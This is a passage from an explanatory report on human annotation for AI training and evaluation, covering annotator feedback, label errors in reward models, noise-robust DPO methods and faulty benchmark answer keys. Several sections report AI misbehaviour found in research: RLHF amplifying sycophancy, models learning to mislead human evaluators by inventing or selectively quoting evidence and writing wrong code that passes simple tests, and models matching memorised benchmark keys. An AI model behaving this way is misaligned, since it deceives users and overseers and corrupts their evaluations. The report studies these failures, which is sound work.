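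Workers who received advice from the researcher revised 56.5% of their reviews, compared with 24.8% in the self-assessment group, and wrote longer revisions. However, the quality of their work did not clearly improve more than the other group's.

The result is less certain because many participants left the experiment or were left out of the analysis. Dow and colleagues analysed 105 of the 207 participants, including 49 of the 67 who got no feedback but only 20 of the 67 who assessed themselves. Weak writers may have left when they saw that each review came with an assessment, which would have raised the average even if nobody learned anything. However, among those who assessed themselves and stayed, ratings of their work rose by about a quarter of a point with each review, which suggests that they learned something.

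The researcher who gave the feedback also rated the reviews, using similar criteria, so workers may have learned to write the kind of review that this researcher liked. Another 408 Mechanical Turk workers rated the reviews and found no significant difference between the groups. They were less consistent judges and could have missed a small improvement, but it is unclear from their ratings whether the feedback made the reviews better for anyone else.

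### Arguments and live discussion

Researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether feedback makes labels more accurate. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) used sentences from a language-processing test in which annotators decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a certain place. The official rules can be surprising. For example, the president of a country counts as having lived there, but someone who works in a city does not.

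In one experiment, 51 workers who only answered the questions got 59% right. Another 116 workers had to explain each answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and then decide again. Their first answers were 66% correct and their final answers were 71% correct, so more than half of the gain over the first group came before they saw anyone else's argument. Knowing that they had to give a reason may have made them read the rules more carefully.

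Persuasive arguments can also lead people to the wrong answer. In an early version of the system, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a mistake because of a good one. The researchers then compared arguments they had written themselves with arguments by other workers. The researchers' arguments changed 46% of answers and the workers' changed 20%, but the changes prompted by the researchers' arguments were no more likely to be towards the correct answer. Accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that could be due to chance. In a lab, annotators may change their answers even more readily, because they know the argument comes from the client.

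*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On 23 sentences of the same kind, accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points from the workers' first answers, with 38 places filled in the discussion groups. It rose by 6.8 points among 12 workers who only read an opposing argument. In a word-association puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, 12 workers went from 66.7% correct to 98.8% after discussion.

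In the chats, people could ask what the other person meant and answer specific objections. In the sentence task, 79% of changed answers changed because an argument convinced the worker, and 18% because the worker learned something about the rules.

It is unclear whether this learning carried over to other sentences. After the experiment, the workers answered four new sentence questions alone. Those who had discussed earlier sentences got 73.9% right, those who had read arguments 69.3%, and those who had done neither 66.7%. This order fits the idea that discussion taught them something, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few questions and workers, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

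### More correct or only more alike

Discussion nearly always makes people agree more, including when it makes their answers no better. Suppose two annotators each answer 70% of two-way questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 49% of questions, both wrong on 9%, and disagree on 42%. If they talk until they agree, and the correct answer wins with probability *q*, their accuracy becomes

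0.49 + 0.42*q*

Their agreement rises from 58% to 100% whatever the value of *q*. If the more stubborn person wins regardless of who is right, *q* is 0.5 and accuracy stays at 70%. If the correct answer wins 80% of the time, accuracy rises to 83%. It cannot exceed 91%, because the two have no reason to discuss the questions they both got wrong. The 95% agreement among OpenAI's researchers after discussion therefore does not measure how often they were right.

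Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested which part of a discussion improves accuracy. Some workers only reconsidered their answers, and others reconsidered after seeing who had disagreed with them. A third set discussed the question in groups of up to three before deciding, and could declare it irresolvable. Only discussion significantly improved accuracy on 25 sentences with known answers. Learning that others disagreed did not help, so the gain probably did not come from workers following the majority. However, the first two sets started with only 24 and 26 people, compared with 316 in the discussion set.

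The researchers also looked at 136 groups in which two people initially agreed and the third disagreed. About half of the groups adopted the majority's answer, and the researchers took this as evidence that their method discouraged groupthink. But the other half includes groups that never reached agreement as well as those in which the minority won, so the result doesn't show that the two sides were equally likely to persuade each other.

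In the discussions, groups were more likely to agree, and to agree on the correct answer, when one member wrote much more than another. This is encouraging for direct contact with a researcher, because the reason may be that someone who understood the rules explained them to the rest. Groups were less likely to settle on the right answer when workers thought that a question needed more expertise than they had.

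In other studies, people came to agree more without becoming much more accurate. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators looked for sponsored posts on social media, with or without explanations written by ChatGPT. The explanations improved every measure of agreement, and agreement rose by 10.61% even for the pair who agreed least. Accuracy in spotting posts that openly disclosed their sponsorship improved by only 3.45%, and annotators still missed some of the hashtags that the explanations highlighted.

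A group can also stop using a category that its members found useful on their own. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators judged whether sentences were hostile to autistic people. Working alone, half of them had labelled certain sentences as prejudiced against disabled people but not against autistic people in particular. When they labelled as a group, they called all of these sentences explicitly anti-autistic. They also felt less confident saying in front of the others that a sentence was not prejudiced. Someone who saw only the group's labels would not know that annotators had chosen the broader category when working alone.

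Annotators' impression that they agree is an unreliable measure of whether they do. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), most students reported that their group had reached consensus, but the average chance-corrected agreement across 23 groups was 0.62. If a researcher ends a call by asking whether everyone agrees, annotators may say yes and still label differently afterward.

A better test is to have annotators label new items separately after the discussion. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators checked plain-language summaries of medical studies and disagreed about whether they described the patients and outcomes correctly. Clearer instructions helped, but not enough, so the researchers had the evaluators discuss their worst disagreements. The evaluators then independently judged 15 new documents, and their agreement on these was higher than across all 75 documents that two people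 had judged. The effect of discussion therefore seems to carry over to new items, although practice may account for some of it and nobody measured whether the evaluators had become more accurate.

A newcomer can reveal standards that a team shares but has not written down. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two experienced ones for the third round of labelling. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, and the other two in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have been wrong, or the other two may have developed a narrower idea of stigma that the guidelines did not convey. If the newcomer had talked to them before labelling, the researchers might never have noticed the difference.

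When the correct label is the one the researcher intended, annotators become more accurate as they learn to think like the researcher. Learning only to think like each other may not make them more accurate. But if a cardiologist defers to the researcher on a medical point, the two will agree more and the label will be worse.

The experiments with known answers are also a better guide to annotation that has correct answers, such as checking whether a sentence satisfies a written rule, where an argument can show that someone is mistaken. They are a weaker guide to choosing the better of two stories, which is closer to Schaekermann and colleagues' other task, judging whether product reviews were sarcastic. The researchers could not measure whether discussion made those judgments more correct, because there was no agreed standard to compare them with.

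### The cost of contact

IBM's researchers do not report how many hours they spent talking to annotators. For the product reviews, the researcher spent about 60 hours over seven days assessing the work of all three groups. The experiment produced 881 reviews that were not plagiarised, so assessing each one took roughly four minutes, compared with the six minutes or so a worker took to write it. At $10 an hour, the low end of what freelance writers charged at the time, those 60 hours would have cost $600, while the workers earned about $220 for all 881 reviews.

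Although someone assessed reviews as they arrived, the researchers had to exclude 52 participants who did not get an assessment in time. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) identifies timeliness as the main difficulty in giving feedback to large numbers of workers. Self-assessment avoids the delay, and it worked at least as well in the researchers' experiment. A lab could write a good checklist once and send it through any number of vendors.

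Live discussion takes workers much longer than reading an argument. In the Cicero experiment, a discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average, while reading and responding to an argument took 14 seconds. Workers had about eight discussions each, on batches of seven or eight questions, and ended up with roughly 1.3 more correct answers, or about 22 minutes of discussion per extra correct answer. Those who only read arguments needed about two and a half minutes per extra correct answer, not counting the time others spent writing the arguments.

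These workers talked to each other, which took none of the researchers' time. If a researcher spent half an hour a week with each of IBM's seven internal annotators, it would take three and a half hours a week. The forty external annotators would take 20 hours, and a project with 300 annotators would take 150, or nearly the full working week of four researchers. A one-hour meeting with a vendor's representative takes no longer when there are more annotators.

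Group calls and shared answers save researchers time, and a researcher can concentrate on the items that cause the most confusion. However, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites research showing that feedback can bias workers towards the particular examples used to train them, so the choice of items matters. Annotators who have spent an hour discussing answers that were too long may start to penalise length where it does no harm.

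Chen and colleagues recommend reserving live discussion for the most difficult work, such as building hard test sets or making decisions with serious consequences. For ordinary training data, they think skipping most quality control and collecting a larger number of imperfect labels may be better value.

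## What label errors do to a trained model

A reward model trained on enough labels can average out most of the annotators' random mistakes. But if many annotators share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, the model learns it too, and more labels from the same people will reinforce it.

### Random errors

Suppose careful annotators would choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*, but random slips reverse a share *e* of the labels. In the data, A then wins with probability

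(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If *p* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.2, A wins 74% of the time instead of 90%. A still wins more often than it loses for any *e* below 0.5, so enough labels will reveal the right order. At 0.5 the labels contain no information.

Label errors weaken the training signal. If answer A would win 90% of comparisons without errors, a 20% error rate lowers its share to 74%. A reward model that fits the data perfectly sets the difference between the two answers' scores to log[P/(1 − P)], where P is A's share of wins. The errors therefore reduce the difference from 2.2 points to 1.05, so the language model gets less than half the extra reward for writing the better answer. The lab also needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to tell which of two answers of similar quality is better, where e is the error rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times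 as many at 40%.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, calculated how much random error training can tolerate in a simplified setting, where prompts form two clusters and each cluster has its own correct answer. With N comparisons, the trained model makes almost no mistakes if

e ≤ 1/2 − C√(log N / N)

C is larger when the prompts in each cluster are more spread out. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 100,000 shrinks the last term to about an eighth of its size, which brings the tolerable error rate much closer to 50%. Comparisons between long chatbot answers are seldom so neatly separated, and less separation means more labels are needed to reach the same result.

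### Shared errors

Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the more confident answer, while the other 40% check the facts and choose the correct answer 90% of the time. When the correct answer is the less confident one, annotators choose it in only 36% of comparisons (0.4 × 0.9). Training on a million such labels would only make the reward model score the wrong answer higher more reliably.

A low overall error rate can hide this problem. If it affects one comparison in ten, and annotators mislabel 64% of those but label all the others correctly, only 6.4% of the labels are wrong. Yet the reward model will rank a tenth of the pairs incorrectly. With 20% random errors and enough labels, it could rank every pair correctly. Agreement checks can also miss such errors, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that just working under the same conditions can give people the same bias.

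Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed one such habit mathematically. Annotators may reward sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief, because agreement seems kinder than correction. The analysis assumes unlimited labels, so a shortage of data can't be the cause of the problem it describes.

Training can turn annotators' moderate preference for agreement into a strong one in the model. Suppose a language model initially agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, and annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 73% of the time, so the reward model scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher. In theory, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With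 β at 1, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 40%. It reaches 65% with β at 0.5 and 97% with β at 0.2.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake for each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several new answers increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the rest. Annotators may not be responsible for every high score, since a reward model could also make this mistake if it hasn't learned the right answer.

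Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief it expresses. They did not test this, but it would apply to Anthropic's 2022 project, in which annotators chose between replies to their own messages.

### The summariser that learned to copy

In OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project, a habit that annotators shared shaped whole models. Ziegler and colleagues used about 60,000 human choices for each of two sources, Reddit posts and news articles, to train models with 774 million parameters. Three annotators then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones for 1,024 texts from each source. At least two of the three preferred the model's summary for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

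The researchers found these results worrying. The models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. They had also learned which sentences to skip. The Reddit model repeated the opening three words of a post in 28% of its summaries, but in only 0.2% when the post began with a word such as "hi" or "hello".

Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each source and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for each before training. The original model had been accurate when it happened to copy, so labels that penalised only inaccuracy would have reinforced copying.

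That does not explain why annotators so strongly preferred the copied sentences to human-written summaries. They even slightly preferred the first three sentences of a text to the trained models' summaries. The researchers suspected that some annotators checked mainly for copying. In OpenAI's 2020 project, however, annotators sometimes had good reasons to prefer an article's opening sentences to the human-written summary.

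The labels would also have misled anyone who used them to choose between models. The researchers trained another version, first on human-written summaries, and it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. Annotators preferred the copying model to this version on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

Annotators on this project agreed with the researchers on fewer than half of the questions, so they probably made many random errors as well. Training could average out the random errors, but not the preference for copying. Another 60,000 labels made in the same way would have strengthened that preference, whereas one sentence in the guidelines might have corrected it, if the researchers had known about it.

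### Experiments with reversed labels

Researchers can measure the effect of label errors by reversing some labels in a dataset and training a model on the result. Many of these experiments use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An early example is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), in which Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a model with 770 million parameters. They measured its win rate, or how often its answers beat those of the model they started from. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

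Label errors can make a reward model worse without the usual tests showing it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels in Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 points. But the average difference between its scores for the preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% were reversed, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

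The two measures differ because accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, however small the lead. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) had found a similar pattern in models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy, but their estimated probabilities moved towards 50%. At the low end of that range, a model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

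Wu next used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the choices improved on a random pick, and when half were reversed they did not improve on it. The damaged models' own scores for the chosen answers still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a lab that watched only those scores would have thought its answers were getting better.

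Random errors can also leave a model with a consistent bias. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of labels were reversed. Length is easy to detect, so the reward model may have relied on it more as other patterns became harder to learn.

The damage depends on the data as well as the error rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on two datasets and had another AI model compare its answers with those it gave before this training. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the trained model's win rate from 67% to 60% on one dataset and from 87% to 34% on the other. In the second case, the model still identified the preferred answer in 93.5% of test pairs. The preferred and rejected answers in that dataset are very different, so a reversed label teaches the model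 to write something clearly worse.

The harm also depends on which comparisons are wrong. Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in score nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing the 30% furthest apart did much less harm. But Gao and colleagues found that it made little difference whether errors were spread evenly or fell mostly on close pairs. The results may differ because Gao's labels on close pairs were wrong at most half the time, while Wu reversed every one, which is more like a shared error than a random one. It is still unclear why reversing all of the clearest pairs did so little damage.

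Real datasets may contain enough errors for these effects to matter. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels in that dataset that a model judged wrong. A language model trained on the altered labels improved more than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the changes corrected more mistakes than they introduced. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, an experiment that reverses 10% of all labels at random is actually testing an error rate of about 30%.

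### Training that allows for errors

A lab that knows its error rate can correct for random errors in the training loss. Let L be the usual loss for a comparison as labelled, and L′ the loss if the label were reversed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains a method called robust DPO, or rDPO, which replaces L with

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e)

For example, suppose the correct label would give a loss of 5, the reversed label would give a loss of 10, and *e* is 0.2. When the label is correct, the formula gives (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10) / 0.6, or 3.33. When the label is wrong, it gives (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5) / 0.6, or 11.67. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × 3.33 + 0.2 × 11.67 = 5, the same as the loss from correct labels. The errors cancel out on average for any values of L and L′.

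The correction gives each label more weight, including the wrong ones. At a 20% error rate, it multiplies L by 1.33 and L′ by −0.33. At 45%, it multiplies them by 5.5 and −4.5, so chance differences in the data have a large effect. At 50%, it is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

A gentler method, cDPO, treats each label as probably rather than certainly correct. ROPO gives less weight to comparisons on which the model is uncertain. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), ROPO, unlike rDPO, doesn't require a known error rate.

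These methods work less well when some comparisons are more error-prone than others. Xu and colleagues tested this by making the chance of a reversed label depend on features such as answer length. They also proposed FA-DPO, which estimates a separate error rate for each comparison. The table shows how often the 1-billion-parameter model identified the preferred answer in test pairs with no added label errors.

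| Method | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

At a 40% error rate, rDPO did worse than making no correction. FA-DPO did far better than the rest, but it had an advantage because the researchers created the errors with the same kind of formula it uses to estimate them. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow such a simple pattern. With no labels reversed, FA-DPO was better than ordinary DPO at identifying preferred answers, but their win rates were about the same.

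Training methods that allow for label errors can also make a model worse when the labels contain few errors. In one test in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO scored 55.0 on clean labels and a robust method scored 35.3. With some errors added, ordinary DPO fell to 45.0 and the robust method reached 63.9. A lab therefore needs a rough idea of its error rate before choosing a method.

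The error rate in a model's training labels can't be determined from the comparisons alone. If annotators choose response A over response B 74% of the time, careful annotators might prefer A 90% of the time with a 20% error rate, or 74% of the time with no errors. A habit that annotators share is even harder to detect, because it looks like a real preference. Someone who knows what the researchers want has to relabel a sample or ask annotators how they are choosing.

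A lab that knows about a particular habit can correct for it directly. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction from the reward that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. To apply it, the lab must reliably detect when an answer endorses a false belief, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied.

### Answers that annotators cannot judge

Annotators are especially likely to make the same errors when a task is too hard for them. If they can't check an answer, they have to judge it by signs such as fluency and confidence, and training then rewards the model for those signs.

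*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the other wrote computer programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the models' work more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. They misjudged 45.7% of programs, up from 31.3% before RLHF. With one of the two reward models used for the reading task, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

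The reading model had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run, even when it was wrong. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of this. The programming model's reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, not from human labels. The researchers used those tests to imitate how people check code.

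Giving annotators an AI assistant could help, but people may trust it too much. In one study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered hard questions with help from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading both helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

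Google DeepMind had more success by dividing the work between people and an AI fact-checker. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. People recruited online judged 75.1% correctly individually and 80.6% by majority vote, while the AI judged 87.7% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

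The researchers then tried giving people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. They did best when they saw only its search results and the passages it had selected, and had to reach their own conclusion. With this help and majority voting, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

The benefit disappeared as evaluators gained experience. In a later round, they judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly when working alone. The search results and passages no longer improved their judgement of the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse. A lab would therefore have to keep testing whether its annotators still need help. AI fact-checkers have probably also improved since then.

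### When disagreement is not an error

Annotators can disagree without anyone being wrong. If 60% of annotators want a medical question answered bluntly and 40% want it answered gently, a single label of "blunt" leaves out what the 40% wanted.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends including each annotator's labels in preference datasets, so that a reward model can learn how much people disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that a single score may oversimplify people's views and proposes using several reward models. Discarding disagreement may also make models overconfident. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found signs of this in models trained on majority votes about whether posts were hateful or merely offensive. It suggests that reward models have the same problem, but this is untested.

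The developer still has to decide how the model will behave. A user who asks a medical question gets one answer, and even an answer that is both blunt and sympathetic will be some annotators' second choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) acknowledges that methods meant to respect different views can still select just one.

Ordinary training makes this choice without anyone discussing it. If 60% of annotators prefer the blunt answer, it scores about 0.4 points higher than the other. With β at 0.1, a model that starts out giving each answer half the time will end up giving the blunt one 98% of the time. A developer who has kept the individual labels can see the split and decide whether to follow the majority, let users choose, or have the model ask users what they want to know.

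Some disagreements shouldn't be treated this way. In a two-to-one split, the annotator in the minority may have misread the text. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that some labels reflect a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on the context, and some no preference.

Asking annotators for their reasons is an imperfect way to tell these apart. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices. On some trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants did not point out the switch in 91% of these trials, and many praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The page did not show both answers together, so participants had to rely on memory.

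Repeating the comparison some weeks later would show whether people on both sides stick to their choices. Even if they do, one side might be applying the guidelines wrongly, and a researcher would have to discuss the rule with them to find out.

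## Human judgement in model evaluations

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for grading answers. People write most of the tasks and answer keys, and their mistakes affect the results more directly than mistakes in training labels do. Training on thousands of examples can average out random errors, but a wrong answer in a key can change the score of every model tested.

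### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Suppose a share *w* of the answers in a key are wrong. A model gets a share *a* of the other questions right, and on the questions with a wrong key it happens to give the key's answer a share *m* of the time. Its score is then

(1 − w)a + wm

If 10% of the answer key is wrong and a model never matches a wrong entry, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A weak model that answers 20% of the questions correctly scores 18%, a loss of only 2 percentage points. A model that answers 95% correctly scores 85.5%, and about two-thirds of its apparent mistakes are correct answers.

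If 10% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model can score higher only by matching some of the wrong answers, for example because it saw the key during training. A model that memorised half of the wrong answers and gets 95% of the other questions right scores 90.5%.

Small error rates in answer keys matter most on tests that models have nearly mastered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% right at the first attempt. If 2% of the answer keys in such a test were wrong, those errors could account for between half and all of the top models' failures.

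### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. One asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety organised the project and describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or graduate degree holders, wrote the questions. They competed for prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question made it into the exam could become a co-author of the paper.

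Contributors first had to show that several leading models could not answer their question. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts passed this check. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each question one to three reviews and helped the contributor improve it. The organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from the roughly 6,000 questions that remained.

The organisers did not expect reviewers to check every solution in full, because the questions were highly specialised. This was risky, because models also "fail" a question when its answer key is wrong. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and no model matched it, those roughly 2,100 questions would have made up 16% of the 13,000 that passed the difficulty check, about five times the original error rate.

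Grading could not reveal the mistakes either. An OpenAI model, o3-mini, compared each answer with the key and allowed for differences in format, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. It was instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer.

### Audits of the exam

Before releasing the exam, the organisers had students from leading American universities solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The organisers, auditors and original authors discussed every suspected error until they agreed. They then removed or revised other questions with similar faults and repeated the audit on another 200. They finally estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. After the release, the organisers paid for reports of errors.

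FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, got a higher figure for chemistry and biology. It used an AI agent and independent experts to check 321 text-only questions, according to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

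The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found about 18% disagreement. The figure would have been 25% if they had counted every question to which a single reviewer objected. They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. That is a good reason to let authors reply, although an author can also talk a reviewer out of a valid objection. The organisers add that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work and are hard to check in the literature. This may explain some of the disagreement, but it also makes those answers hard for anyone else to confirm.

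In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba tried to repair Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation of the answer, which doesn't affect scores. One question with a wrong answer key described a small model that drafts text and a larger one that accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the larger model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The key gave a rate below 100% because of tiny numerical differences between computations, but in theory the rate is exactly 100%.

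GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the text-only questions in the original exam and 43.3% on those in the revised one. On the questions whose wording or answer the researchers had changed, its score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If the whole improvement came from these questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only exam (9.95 points divided by 38.04). Most other models' results imply nearly the same share.

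The faults affected some models more than others. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9 with the new key, though no model overtook another. The new key may favour AI models somewhat, because the researchers used models' repeated attempts as evidence when deciding what to revise, although human experts made the final decision. Alibaba also had its own models on the list, but Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, about as much as its competitors.

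Scores on the original exam have since risen substantially. In the ranking on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's page *Humanity's Last Exam*, which predates the newest models, Claude Fable 5 is first with 55.5%. If 15.4% of the exam's answers are wrong and models never give those wrong answers, a perfect model would score about 85%, so Fable 5 had reached about two-thirds of the possible score. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The exam's organisers have promised to release their own version and to keep correcting and extending it.

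### Coding tests that fail correct programs

Evaluations that run a model's code against tests can still contain errors of human judgement, because people write the tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a fault in real software and checks its repair with tests that the model cannot see. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and kept 500.

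In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults had survived in the benchmark. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. A second team checked any fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In one, the tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function another name would fail.

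These 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. A model that solved everything except the 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. But models could pass some of the faulty problems by remembering the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included an option that the tests required but the description left out.

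OpenAI audited only problems that a model tended to fail, so its method was good at finding tests that were too strict. The sample would seldom have included problems whose tests were too lenient, because a model can pass those with an incomplete repair. The audit therefore cannot show how much lenient tests raised scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test, but later withdrew that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately.

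The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249. The engineers were more likely to find several faults in one task. They also chose overly lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. Lenient tests may help explain how the best models could score 80.3% on a benchmark in which roughly 30% of the tasks were broken.

Both benchmarks reuse repairs from public software projects, where programmers decide what they want through long discussions. The model is given only a short description, but the tests reflect everything the programmers eventually agreed on. Annotators face a similar problem when they receive guidelines without the conversation that produced them. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for evaluating models, so that somebody can check the description against the tests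 first.

### Vendors that publish benchmarks

Vendors have the experts needed to write such tests, and several now publish their own. Scale was already selling training data to leading developers when it helped create Humanity's Last Exam. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page ranks models on work in law, banking, consulting, medicine and other fields, using tasks the company built with its own experts and industry partners. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether models can do professional tax work.

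These companies sell training data to the developers whose models they rank. A low score can draw attention to a weakness that the vendor's data might correct, and the same experts could write both the test and similar tasks for sale. If a lab bought those tasks, its model would improve on the benchmark, perhaps by more than it improved at the work the benchmark is meant to measure. Vendors also have a reason to be fair, since a lab that distrusts the ranking can buy its data elsewhere.

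A model's pass rate depends partly on where the vendor sets the pass mark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads both the APEX test of long office tasks, with 75.5%, and Surge's tax test, where it passes 10.8% of attempts. The two tests cover different work, but Surge also counts an attempt as a pass only if it earns at least 95% on the rubric. An accountant might be able to correct and use work that earned 90%, but the published pass rate counts it as a failure, just like work that is useless.

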